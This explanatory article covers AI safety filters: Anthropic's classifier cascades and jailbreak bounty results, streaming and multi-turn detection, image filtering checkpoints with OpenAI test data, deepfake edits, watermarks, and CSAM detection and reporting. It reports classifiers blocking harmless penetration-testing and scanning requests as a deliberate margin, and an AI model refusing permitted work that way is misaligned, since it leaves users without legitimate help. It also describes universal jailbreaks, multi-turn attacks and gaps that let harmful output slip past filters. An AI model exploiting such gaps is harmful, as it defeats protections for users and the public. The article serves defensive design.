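There is good evidence that the change of approach improved robustness, but only weak evidence for how the newer systems rank against each other. At the original system's rate of failure, people would have found about 19 vulnerabilities across the three newer systems, but they found 8. They found one in the last system, compared with the 1.7 predicted by the rate for the cascade before it, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The test conditions also changed between systems. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade with the small screening model, although this took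 substantial effort and automated tools.

The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the separate classifiers in the new paper's own tests, the drop is only about a third. Both intermediate systems refused a smaller share of ordinary traffic than the final one.

Such low rates are possible only when the rules are narrow. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that covered most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity. Anthropic said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a per-session rate that isn't directly comparable with the refusal rates above. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered them.

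Anthropic reduced the harm from such mistakes by sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, so a student who asked about protein would still get an answer. This works when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities, as with advanced biology. It would not help with a request for threats against a neighbour, which a weaker model could write just as well.

The company also deliberately blocked requests that were probably harmless but close to the boundary, and it calls this a safety margin. In cybersecurity, Anthropic intended to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, because the classifier could not confirm that permission. It meant to allow debugging and other routine defensive work, but it blocked a large fraction of requests in the category between routine work and penetration testing, such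 as scans of publicly accessible systems.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff narrowed the margin for biology. They rewrote the rules to spell out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but it did not publish how many it missed before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

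### The cascade step by step

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* works as follows:

1. While the generating model writes an answer, a probe scores the exchange.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues without any further check.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a guard model, which reads the prompt and the answer so far.
4. The system combines the two results: final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard model score.
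5. If the final score exceeds a second threshold, the system stops the answer. Otherwise the answer continues.

The combined score is useful because the probe and the guard model tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic ran the cascade on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the guard model, and the system would have refused about 50. It was acceptable for the probe to be wrong about nearly all the exchanges it flagged, because a flag only led to another check.

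The saving comes from screening cheaply. Let the guard model's cost for one exchange be 1. The previous cascade screened all traffic with a language model that cost about a third as much, and it passed on about 10%:

average cost = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

Screening used more than three quarters of that compute. A probe needs almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of what it screened, so the average fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

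A cascade's main weakness is that the guard model never checks what the probe misses. If a probe catches 95% of violations and the guard model catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches only 85.5%. Builders should measure the recall of the whole cascade and set the probe's threshold low enough to flag almost every violation.

Google's version uses two thresholds on the probe's score. A prompt with a very low score passes, one with a very high score counts as harmful, and only those in between go to a guard model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Unlike Anthropic's design, this one lets the probe flag a prompt on its own, so a harmless prompt with a very high score is flagged without being checked by the guard model.

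### Checking text while it streams

A filter for streamed text has to classify an answer before it is complete. After every token, Anthropic's 2025 output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the stream if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

Training such a filter is awkward because each training example has one label for the whole text. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by giving much more weight in training to the places where their probe's score was highest. The probe could then rate the opening as harmless and raise its score only when the harm appeared. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so a single odd word would not stop an answer.

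OpenAI can return moderation scores with a generated answer, but when the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the full text is available. An app without a streaming classifier can either hold back the answer until the scores arrive, or show the text immediately and withdraw it if a score is too high.

Holding back an answer until it has been checked prevents exposure but removes the main benefit of streaming. If a reply takes 20 seconds to generate, the user looks at an empty screen for that long and then waits for the check. Withdrawing an answer after it appears keeps the service fast, but the user may already have read or copied it. That may be acceptable for a mild insult, but not for instructions for building a weapon.

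A service can compromise by keeping the displayed text a few sentences behind what the filter has checked, so it can stop most harmful passages before they appear. It can also stream ordinary conversations and hold back only the answers to prompts that an earlier check found suspicious. AI agents need a stricter rule. The check should finish before the agent acts, because an app can delete a sentence but may not be able to undo a payment or a sent email.

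The software around the filter needs testing too. During the attacks on Anthropic's prototype, one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error.

### Danger that builds over a conversation

In a hypothetical conversation, a user describes being dismissed from a job at an office and wanting the manager to suffer. An hour later, the user asks what time the office closes, then which entrance the staff use, and then how long the police take to reach that part of town. Each question is harmless on its own, and the angry message is not a plan, so a filter that checks one message at a time may score all of them as low risk.

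According to *Conf-Guard* (2026), most classifiers are built to judge single turns and cannot use the earlier conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the patterns inside a model that indicate harm shift as a conversation develops and often differ from those in single prompts. A probe trained on single prompts may therefore be tuned to the wrong pattern.

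The generating model's refusals can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open models with two harmful goals. The models nearly always responded safely at first, but the share of safe responses fell to as little as 15% in longer conversations. The study is small, but it suggests that the filter may matter most late in a conversation, when a filter that reads only the latest message misses the most context.

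The obvious remedy is to give the filter the whole conversation each time, but this can take a lot of computation. In a conversation of 20 equally long messages, a filter that rereads everything after each new message reads 210 messages instead of 20. Systems can avoid much of this work by storing earlier calculations. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) instead condenses each message into a compact numerical summary, looks for patterns across the summaries, and goes back to the detailed text only where necessary. On 14,038 test conversations it reached an F1 of 0.94, which was 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7, with half the false positive rate.

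More context can also make a filter less accurate. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector that calculates how training on a prompt would change the model, then compares that change with a fixed pattern from unsafe prompts. The detector scored groups of consecutive user messages and used the highest score for the whole conversation. It separated attacks from synthetic harmless conversations almost perfectly, but when the harmless conversations were realistic, it worked best scoring one message at a time.

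The two results are compatible, because Hu and colleagues trained their detector to judge conversations, while the other method applied a fixed pattern to longer and longer text. But the second result suggests that a filter that performs well in tests on artificial small talk may flag many real users who discuss crime novels or security work at length.

A filter is also more likely to make a mistake at some point in a long conversation. If it checks 30 parts of a conversation and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is about 26%. A threshold that works for short chats can therefore be too low for long ones.

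Even a correct flag may leave a reviewer with a hundred messages and no indication of which ones matter. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* notes that existing methods do not identify which parts of a conversation contain the relevant evidence. A service can help the reviewer by storing the score after each message, which shows where the risk began to rise.

A company has to keep records to find misuse spread over several conversations. Anthropic requires all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability, including traffic from business customers, to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. It logs all human access to this data and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing therefore lose some privacy, including the great majority who have never attempted an attack.

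## Filtering images

Image services check the written prompt, any picture the user uploads, and the finished picture. Filtering the prompt's text is not enough, because an uploaded photo may contain something the prompt does not mention, and the generator fills in many details that the user never specified.

### What each checkpoint catches

Checking the prompt usually takes less computation than checking an uploaded or finished image, and a refusal at this stage avoids generating the image. The prompt can also reveal a purpose that the finished image would not show. Uploaded images need their own check because a prompt can refer to an image without describing it. Hash matching finds only copies of known illegal files, so a service also needs a model that can classify new ones. Only the check on the finished image examines what the user would receive.

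These made-up requests show where each check helps.

| Request | Prompt check | Upload check | Finished-picture check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A medieval battlefield at dusk"; the model draws severed limbs | Passes | Nothing to check | Can catch it |
| "Make this brighter", with a photo of a mutilated body | Passes | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| "A flooded polling station, so people stay at home" | Can catch it | Nothing to check | Probably passes, since the picture shows only a flood |
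| "Put him in handcuffs", with a photo of a colleague | Probably passes | Passes | Probably passes |

Generators also make mistakes that no prompt check could predict. According to the model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, a Google DeepMind generator released in February 2026, the model occasionally confuses left and right and infrequently copies parts of the user's picture into the new one. Something in the background of an upload could therefore reappear where the user did not ask for it.

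OpenAI checks the text of an image request twice. Classifiers check the request first, and if it passes, a multimodal guard model checks all text and images that go into the generator. The second check is useful because the text may have changed since the first. For example, in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the system can search the web and expand a short prompt into a detailed plan. The same guard model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

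Runway checks at the same three points. According to McDowell, it usually scans the prompt and any uploaded image or video with safety classifiers, generates the output if they pass, and scans the result before showing or blocking it. The Google DeepMind card describes safeguards applied before release. The company ran evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, and used the results to improve the model and inform its decisions. This work can make forbidden pictures rarer, but unlike Runway's and OpenAI's checks, it cannot stop an individual picture once the model is released.

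### How software judges a picture

A small image classifier works much like a trained text classifier, except that it learns from labelled pictures. It is fast, but it usually cannot read words in the picture, so it could miss a threat written on a poster.

This gap has become more important because generators can now draw long passages of legible text. OpenAI asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found a few accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI then wrote an image version of its biological safety policy and had the guard model apply it to every input and output.

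OpenAI tested the guard model on 772 images in this risk category and reported recall and precision comparable to those of its text system, but it gave no figures for either. Precision depends partly on how often the guard model flags harmless images, such as a biology textbook's diagram of a toxin, and OpenAI did not say whether the test included any.

For the next version, Images 2.5, OpenAI tested the image models for dangerous knowledge more directly. It took questions from its biology and cybersecurity tests for language models, had the image models write their reasoning and answers inside a picture, and graded only the final answers. Neither of the two models in that release reached the company's threshold for high capability in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

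A multimodal guard model can read a poster and relate its words to the scene, but it may take a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds per picture. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), its November release can produce a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, so a two-second check would add a third to the wait. *SafeVision* (2025) presents an image guard model that addresses this delay with two modes. One only classifies, for quick screening, and the other also writes an explanation. A service could combine them in a cascade.

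Builders should test any of these tools on images from their own generator. Generated images differ from real-world ones in quality, style and layout, which can make a classifier less accurate.

### How much the checks overlap

OpenAI tested the prompt check and the image check in Images 2.0 separately on the same violating pictures. The system drew these pictures even when the prompt check would have refused the request, so OpenAI could see which checks would have stopped each one. The table gives results for the standard (instant) mode and the thinking mode.

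| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by at least one | 658 | 406 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In the standard mode, the image check missed 87 of the 685 violating pictures and the prompt check missed 156. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, the number that escaped both would be about:

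685 × (87 ÷ 685) × (156 ÷ 685) ≈ 20

The actual number was 27, so the misses overlapped somewhat. The prompt check caught 78% of the pictures that the image check caught, but only 69% of those it missed. Some violations were probably hard for both, perhaps because they fell near the boundary of a rule. The evidence for this is weak, though, because independent checks would produce a gap this large by chance about one time in 20.

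In the thinking mode, the same calculation predicts about 56 escapes if the checks are independent, close to the actual 58. But both checks were weaker in this mode. The prompt check's recall fell from 77% to 48%, and the image check's fell from 87% to 77%.

One likely reason is that the thinking model is trained to turn forbidden requests into safe pictures instead of refusing them, a method that OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduced. If it does so mostly when the request is plainly forbidden, the remaining violations will come from prompts that look more innocent, which are also harder for a prompt check to catch.

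The image check therefore matters more in the thinking mode. Without it, 242 of the 464 violating pictures would have reached users, compared with 107 without the prompt check.

A company that measures its checks separately and multiplies the miss rates may overestimate its protection. In the standard mode, it would have expected to catch 97.1% of violating pictures, but the true figure was 96.1%, which means about a third more got through than expected. Running all the checks on the same test items and counting what escapes every one avoids this error.

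Adding a check also adds false positives. If each of two checks wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images, together they would flag up to 0.2%. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, and at that scale the two checks could block up to about 8 million harmless images a week. The real number is unknown because the test did not measure false positives.

### What the test cannot show

The adversarial prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, and they cover only the kinds of request that OpenAI's testers thought of.

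The grading model is another source of uncertainty. Taking the consensus of ten judgements reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. If the grader did not recognise an extremist symbol, for example, all ten judgements would probably be wrong. If the guard model also failed to recognise it, the picture would count as safe and would not appear among the 27 misses. Human reviewers could estimate how often this happens by checking a sample of the pictures that the grader passed.

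The results for the thinking mode are also less certain than they would be if all 6,944 pictures came from different prompts. The first run produced very few violations, so OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts again to collect more violations. One difficult prompt may therefore account for several of the 58 misses.

Finally, the test does not measure what happens when a user keeps trying. About 0.87% of attempts in the standard mode produced a forbidden picture that neither check caught. If a user made 100 similar attempts, each with that same chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 58%. A real service can reduce this risk by acting on the account after repeated blocks. For example, OpenAI uses automated and human review for biological misuse, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of it.

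### What Images 2.5 changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026 with two models, Sunburst and Flare. The company now uses a language model to check the prompt against its policies. It also began analyzing uploads and prompts together, which could help when a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks to see them in handcuffs.

The new evaluation ran both models and Images 2.0 on the same fixed set of adversarial prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that produced an unsafe image the safeguards would not have blocked, overall and for some categories.

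| Category | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |

Most of the figures improved, but none of the differences from Images 2.0 was statistically significant. Some of the samples were evidently small. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the fall from 2.56% to zero would be a difference of one unsafe picture. Those for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, with four unsafe pictures from Images 2.0, two from Flare and one from Sunburst.

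The evidence that the models produced safe pictures more often is stronger. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 77.0% of all prompts and Flare for 79.4%, compared with 75.2% for Images 2.0. Both increases were statistically significant, but OpenAI made 60 comparisons and did not adjust for that number. About three could have been significant by chance, and 12 were significant.

The filters themselves changed less. They blocked about 95% of the unsafe results from Sunburst and 93% of those from both Flare and Images 2.0. Flare's small advantage over Images 2.0 therefore seems to come from the model's own behaviour.

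How much a service depends on its filters varies greatly by category. With Sunburst, 89.1% of the sexual prompts were blocked and 10.4% produced a safe picture. Of the hate prompts, 11.9% were blocked and 87.7% produced a safe picture. If the filters stopped working, the model's training would still prevent most hateful pictures in such a test but probably few sexual ones. Engineers could use this information to decide what to switch off during an outage.

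Results from the two system cards are not directly comparable. Images 2.0 let through 0.87% of prompts in the standard mode in its own card, but its rate in the later card was 1.64%. OpenAI does not explain the difference, which could come from the prompts, the grading or the version of the safeguards. Comparing the first figure with Sunburst's 1.09% would suggest that safety had got worse, although Sunburst did slightly better when OpenAI tested the two systems side by side.

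### Editing photographs of real people

Changing a photograph of a real person is the hardest case for an image filter. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described a generator that could transform an input image. A later version, Images 2.5, keeps more of a picture's details when the user changes its setting or style, and OpenAI says Images 2.6 keeps characters consistent through repeated edits.

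An advertising studio needs a model that can preserve a person's face, but the same ability helps someone make a deepfake, a realistic picture that falsely shows a real person doing or suffering something. Preserving the face more faithfully makes the false scene more believable.

The example of the colleague in handcuffs shows why some harmful images are hard to catch at any of the three checkpoints. The photo is ordinary, the instruction could be for a costume party invitation, and the finished picture contains no nudity or gore. The harm comes from showing a real man, without his consent, in an arrest that never happened. No picture shows whether its subject consented, and because generators can invent faces, the finished picture doesn't even show whether the man is real.

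Analysing the photo and the instruction together solves part of this problem, because the software can then recognise that the person comes from an uploaded photo and that the edit would show him under arrest. The software still cannot tell whether the two men planned the joke together, or whether the user is the man in the photo. A service could compare his face with a verified picture of the account holder, but it would then have to run face recognition on everyone who appears in an upload, including people who have never used the service.

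A rule for such edits could take one of three forms:

- **Forbid all edits of people.** This is simple to enforce, but it would stop someone from repairing a scratched photo of their grandparents.
- **Allow edits if the user says the person agreed.** This would permit most harmless uses, but a user who wanted to hurt someone could simply lie.
- **Forbid certain results, such as nudity, injuries or arrests, for any person in an uploaded photo.** This would wrongly block an actor who wanted to preview stage wounds, but it depends on things that software can check.

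The third option is usually the best choice for a public service, because its mistakes mostly leave users without a picture, while the second option's mistakes can damage someone's reputation or put them in danger. A service for film studios could reasonably make an exception for actors who have signed a release, because staff can verify the document.

Filters that check for famous people do little to protect everyone else. Microsoft's default checks for image generation cover public figures, but not private people such as colleagues or classmates. Private people may also find it harder to correct a false picture, because newspapers are unlikely to investigate it. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised edits of photographs of real people, many of whom were not famous.

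Repeated edits to a photo may each be small enough to pass the filter, yet together produce a picture far from the original. A service that compares each new version only with the previous one can miss this change, so it should also keep the first upload for comparison while the user is editing.

The published tests provide little evidence of how well these measures work. OpenAI puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in a category called "Other", along with religious satire, attempts to get around the safeguards and several other subjects. The system let through 1.64% of prompts in this category with Sunburst, 1.53% with Flare and 2.08% with Images 2.0. The rate for depictions of real people alone could be much higher or lower. A company that plans to offer photo editing should run a separate test, using photographs of people who have agreed to take part.

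### Tracing a picture after release

OpenAI adds two kinds of provenance mark, which help people find out where a picture came from. One is C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record in the image file that other software can read automatically. The other is an invisible watermark, a pattern in the picture itself that a detector can find. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used a watermark together with internal software for recognising its own pictures. With Images 2.5, it adopted SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind.

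Metadata and watermarks complement each other. Metadata can contain readable details about a picture's origin, but a screenshot does not copy it and some websites remove it. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but it carries less information, and heavy alteration may damage it.

Neither mark filters content. The service also marks permitted pictures, and a forbidden picture that gets past the checks looks the same to viewers with or without a mark.

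If the colleague finds the false arrest photo online and reports it, staff can read its metadata and run the watermark detector. A match suggests that the picture came from an AI tool, and the metadata may show which one. Google also uses SynthID for its own generators, so the watermark alone may not identify the company. To find the user, staff would need records that connect the picture to an account. They could then look for similar pictures from that account and add the request to the tests for the filter that missed it.

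Staff should not treat a missing mark as proof that a picture is genuine or that another company made it. Someone may have removed the mark, or made the picture on their own computer with an open model that never added one. A mark does not prove deception either, because a harmless birthday card made with the same tool would also carry it.

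## Detecting and reporting child sexual abuse material

OpenAI tested its image filters on forbidden pictures that its own generators produced. Companies cannot lawfully do this with CSAM, because possessing the material is a crime in most countries, even for testing. They therefore rely on specialised tools to detect it, and they have legal duties when they find it.

### How the law limits testing and training

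According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), US law prohibits red teaming an AI model with CSAM, even if the material is simulated. OpenAI has supported a New York bill that would give companies clear legal protection for responsibly detecting and reporting CSAM.

Researchers are also looking for indirect tests. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, describes a way to check whether a generative model can produce illegal content. The method does not involve prompting the model for such content. Such a test could show that a model is dangerous, but it would not measure how many illegal images a filter misses.

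The restrictions also make it harder for an engineer who is unsure about a flagged image to check it with another classifier. OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected CSAM to its general moderation model, and only organisations it has approved can use its dedicated CSAM classifier.

### Matching known images

Hash matching finds copies of pictures that experts have already confirmed as abusive. The simplest kind uses a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint calculated from the exact contents of a file. It identifies only perfect copies, because saving the picture in another format produces a completely different fingerprint. A perceptual hash is calculated from the picture's appearance, so similar pictures have similar fingerprints.

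Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, is the dominant perceptual hash for this purpose. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, is easier to examine because its code is public. Documentation for one version on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, describes roughly these steps:

1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels and converts it to shades of grey.
2. It smooths the result and shrinks it again, to a grid of 64 × 64.
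3. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It keeps 256 numbers that describe the coarse patterns.
4. It finds the median of those numbers, then writes 1 for each number above the median and 0 for each of the others.

The result is a fingerprint of 256 ones and zeros, or bits. Colour and fine detail have little effect on it.

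To compare two pictures, software counts the positions where their fingerprints differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The eight-bit strings 10110010 and 10010011, for example, differ in the third and last positions, so their distance is 2. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) reports that PDQ's developers consider a distance of 30 or less a confident match. The software documentation gives 31, but the difference rarely matters because distances between PDQ fingerprints are nearly always even.

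Two unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, a distance of 128. If the bits were independent, the standard deviation would be:

√(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8

A distance of 30 would then be about 12 standard deviations below the average, so unrelated pictures would almost never match by chance. But Dalins and colleagues found that some bits were biased in real pictures, particularly abuse images, probably because pictures of the same kind share visual features. The false match rate therefore has to be measured on real pictures. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) examined distances between unrelated images, and between images and their altered versions, at the scale of a million images.

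Dalins and colleagues, who worked at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten police investigations. After they changed the file format, 99.96% of the images still matched the original, and about 95% had an identical fingerprint. PDQ also worked well on moderately shrunk images. It was much less reliable when a change added or removed a substantial part of the picture. A higher cut-off would catch more of these altered copies but also produce more false matches.

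The same calculation shows why new material escapes:

| Picture compared with a known image | Typical distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 0 | Match |
| A copy in another file format | 0 or 2 | Match |
| A newly generated picture | About 128 | No match |

The fingerprint of a new abusive picture is as far from every fingerprint on the list as a holiday photo's would be. Changing the cut-off cannot solve this, because the fingerprint contains no information about whether a picture shows abuse.

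A company needs both matching software and a list of fingerprints of known CSAM, and some suppliers provide only one of them. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives companies' reports of CSAM, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline. NCMEC has a separate list for AI-generated CSAM, so copies of a generated picture can match once experts have confirmed it and added its fingerprint.

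For an image generator, hash matching is most useful on uploads, because the images it produces are nearly always new. Services that only return text need to check uploads too, since OpenAI has seen users upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask the model to describe it.

### Classifiers for new images

Detecting new images requires a classifier. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build one.

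Developers can train a classifier on confirmed CSAM, which requires cooperation with an organisation such as NCMEC that may lawfully hold it. They can also avoid using CSAM by combining a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. This system is easier to build, but it can miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or there is no explicit nudity. It could also misclassify young-looking adults because it relies on estimated age.

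Buyers often cannot find out which method a product uses. In April 2026, François and colleagues counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM, and most of the third-party tools that platforms disclosed using came from Google or Thorn, a child safety nonprofit. Suppliers published little about their tools' accuracy. François and colleagues proposed that trusted organisations run closed test servers, where developers would submit their models and receive scores without handling the test images.

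Handling the files remains a problem even with a classifier. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a service, built with Thorn, that converts each picture or video into a list of numbers, permanently deletes the original from Hive's systems, and classifies the numbers. Hive therefore does not store CSAM, but customers cannot rely on it to keep the evidence.

### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

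On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a CSAM image classifier, free for vetted organisations, along with its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (2026). A model card documents how developers built and tested a model and where it performs poorly. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the release, says this was the first model card for a CSAM classifier (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

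OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with help from NCMEC, using access-controlled data from past cases. The classifier also separately indicates whether an image may be AI-generated.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the main comparison. On images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged F images and A of them were abusive, its precision was A ÷ F. The new precision is:

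A ÷ (0.52 × F) ≈ 1.92 × (A ÷ F)

Precision therefore almost doubled, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. An invented case with 200 abusive images among 1,000 flags shows the effect on reviewers:

| | Existing tool | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive images among them | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 800 | 320 |
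| Precision | 20% | 38% |

Wrong flags fall by 60% in this example, while total flags fall by 48%. At most about 52% of the old tool's flags can have been correct, because the new classifier found roughly as many abusive images with only 52% as many flags. The published figures don't show either tool's actual precision or how many abusive images both tools missed.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each measured something different. At fal, which hosts generative media models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This precision would probably be lower if fal included weaker flags. invideo AI, a video-making service, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This is a weaker measure of accuracy, since a company can have other reasons to ban a user or not to. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, measured recall only for drawings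 and animations, and found that the classifier detected 90% of those that sexualised children.

The most worrying result is a racial gap in detection. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main classifier signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an image tagged as Black.

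The cause of the disparity is unclear. The training data may contain too few such images or too little variety among them, and the racial tags are an imperfect measure of appearance. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers have not published comparable results. Camille François, who co-wrote the article, is ROOST's founding president, so its praise for the model card is not fully independent. The disparity is a reason for caution regardless of how open the company has been.

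A company that uses the classifier could lower its threshold, though this would also produce more wrong flags. It could also run a second classifier trained on different data and check whether it catches images the first misses. Reviewers who handle the highest scores first should also check samples from lower in the queue, because a classifier that misses more images from one group may also give that group's images lower scores.

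ROOST also notes that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. According to the model card, precision on a prepared test set can be very different from precision in real traffic.

### From a hit to a report

OpenAI's developer guide recommends that companies prepare before their software flags an upload as suspected child sexual abuse material. They should register with NCMEC or their local hotline and write down who reviews such cases, who can ban a user, and who calls the police.

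The app blocks the edit and stops anyone from viewing or sharing the file. Staff should not copy the picture into a chat or an error report, because each copy is another illegal file and may expose a colleague to the image. The company can suspend the account while it investigates.

A trained person should check whether the hash match or classifier score is right, using tools that limit exposure, such as blurring or a greyscale view. The reviewer should also consider the context, because a flagged conversation may come from a child who is describing abuse and needs help rather than a ban. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have commissioned joint guidance on responding to such disclosures. If a child is in immediate danger, staff should contact the emergency services without waiting for the rest of the procedure.

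The company preserves the file as evidence, storing it securely with the account details, upload time, and any prompts and related messages. Banning a user should not automatically delete these records. Safety identifiers help staff find other uploads by the same person.

In the United States, reports of child sexual abuse material go to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting system. OpenAI advises developers to include as much information as possible to help identify the suspect and find the right police force. An IP address, for example, can indicate which country or region should handle the case.

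OpenAI says that its child safety team reports all instances of CSAM, including uploads and requests, and immediately bans the accounts. If there is evidence of continuing abuse, staff investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling. In November 2026, OpenAI also announced warnings for attempts to find abusive material, with a 24-hour pause in access to ChatGPT. When the violation occurs in another company's app, OpenAI notifies the developer, who can ban the user. OpenAI bans developers who fail to correct a persistent pattern of such activity.

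### The US reporting duty

The main US rule, section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code, requires a provider that obtains actual knowledge of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible". A 2024 amendment extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $1 million.

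The federal definition of child sexual abuse material covers visual depictions, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child and images altered to show an identifiable child. A company therefore cannot ignore a realistic image just because a model generated it.

The statute does not require a provider to monitor its users or search for CSAM. A service that never scans uploads may have little to report, while one that scans carefully will have more work and more legal obligations. The statute also lets providers decide much of what a report contains, so a company can comply without sending enough information to find a suspect.

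Actual knowledge is easy to establish when a trained reviewer has confirmed a picture, but less clear when there is only an unchecked classifier score, particularly if many flags are wrong. A company should get legal advice on this before launch, and it should not leave flags unread to try to avoid the duty to report.

After reporting, the provider must preserve the contents of the report for one year, store them securely and limit staff access to what is necessary. These rules let the provider keep evidence that the ban on possession would otherwise seem to forbid, but they don't permit it to build its own training collection from the material it finds.

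### What Coop provides for small companies

OpenAI offers its classifier for free, but only to organisations that can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. A large company can build a system to do this, but an app developer with five employees probably can't, so small companies could be excluded.

ROOST's Coop is free software for reviewing flagged content and reporting CSAM. A company connects detection tools to it, including hash matching, Google's classifier and now OpenAI's. Coop queues flagged items for a reviewer, who can examine them and record a decision. If the reviewer confirms CSAM, Coop can send the report to NCMEC. It can also apply enforcement rules automatically and handle appeals. ROOST says that Coop is the only free tool that provides both review and reporting.

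Coop runs on the company's own servers, so the company still needs someone to install it, keep it secure and restrict who can open the queue. The company also needs trained reviewers, psychological support for them, and a person on call for urgent cases. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, offers small teams free guidance through its Pathways programme, and eligible members can get a licence for PhotoDNA.

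### Whether more reports help investigators

Better access to detection will probably increase the number of reports, and investigators already have too many. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026) reports that police and nonprofits are finding it harder to keep up with the volume. In 2019, before current image generators existed, Dalins and colleagues warned that compulsory reports of violent material from many providers could rapidly overwhelm police unless police had a reliable way to recognise similar files.

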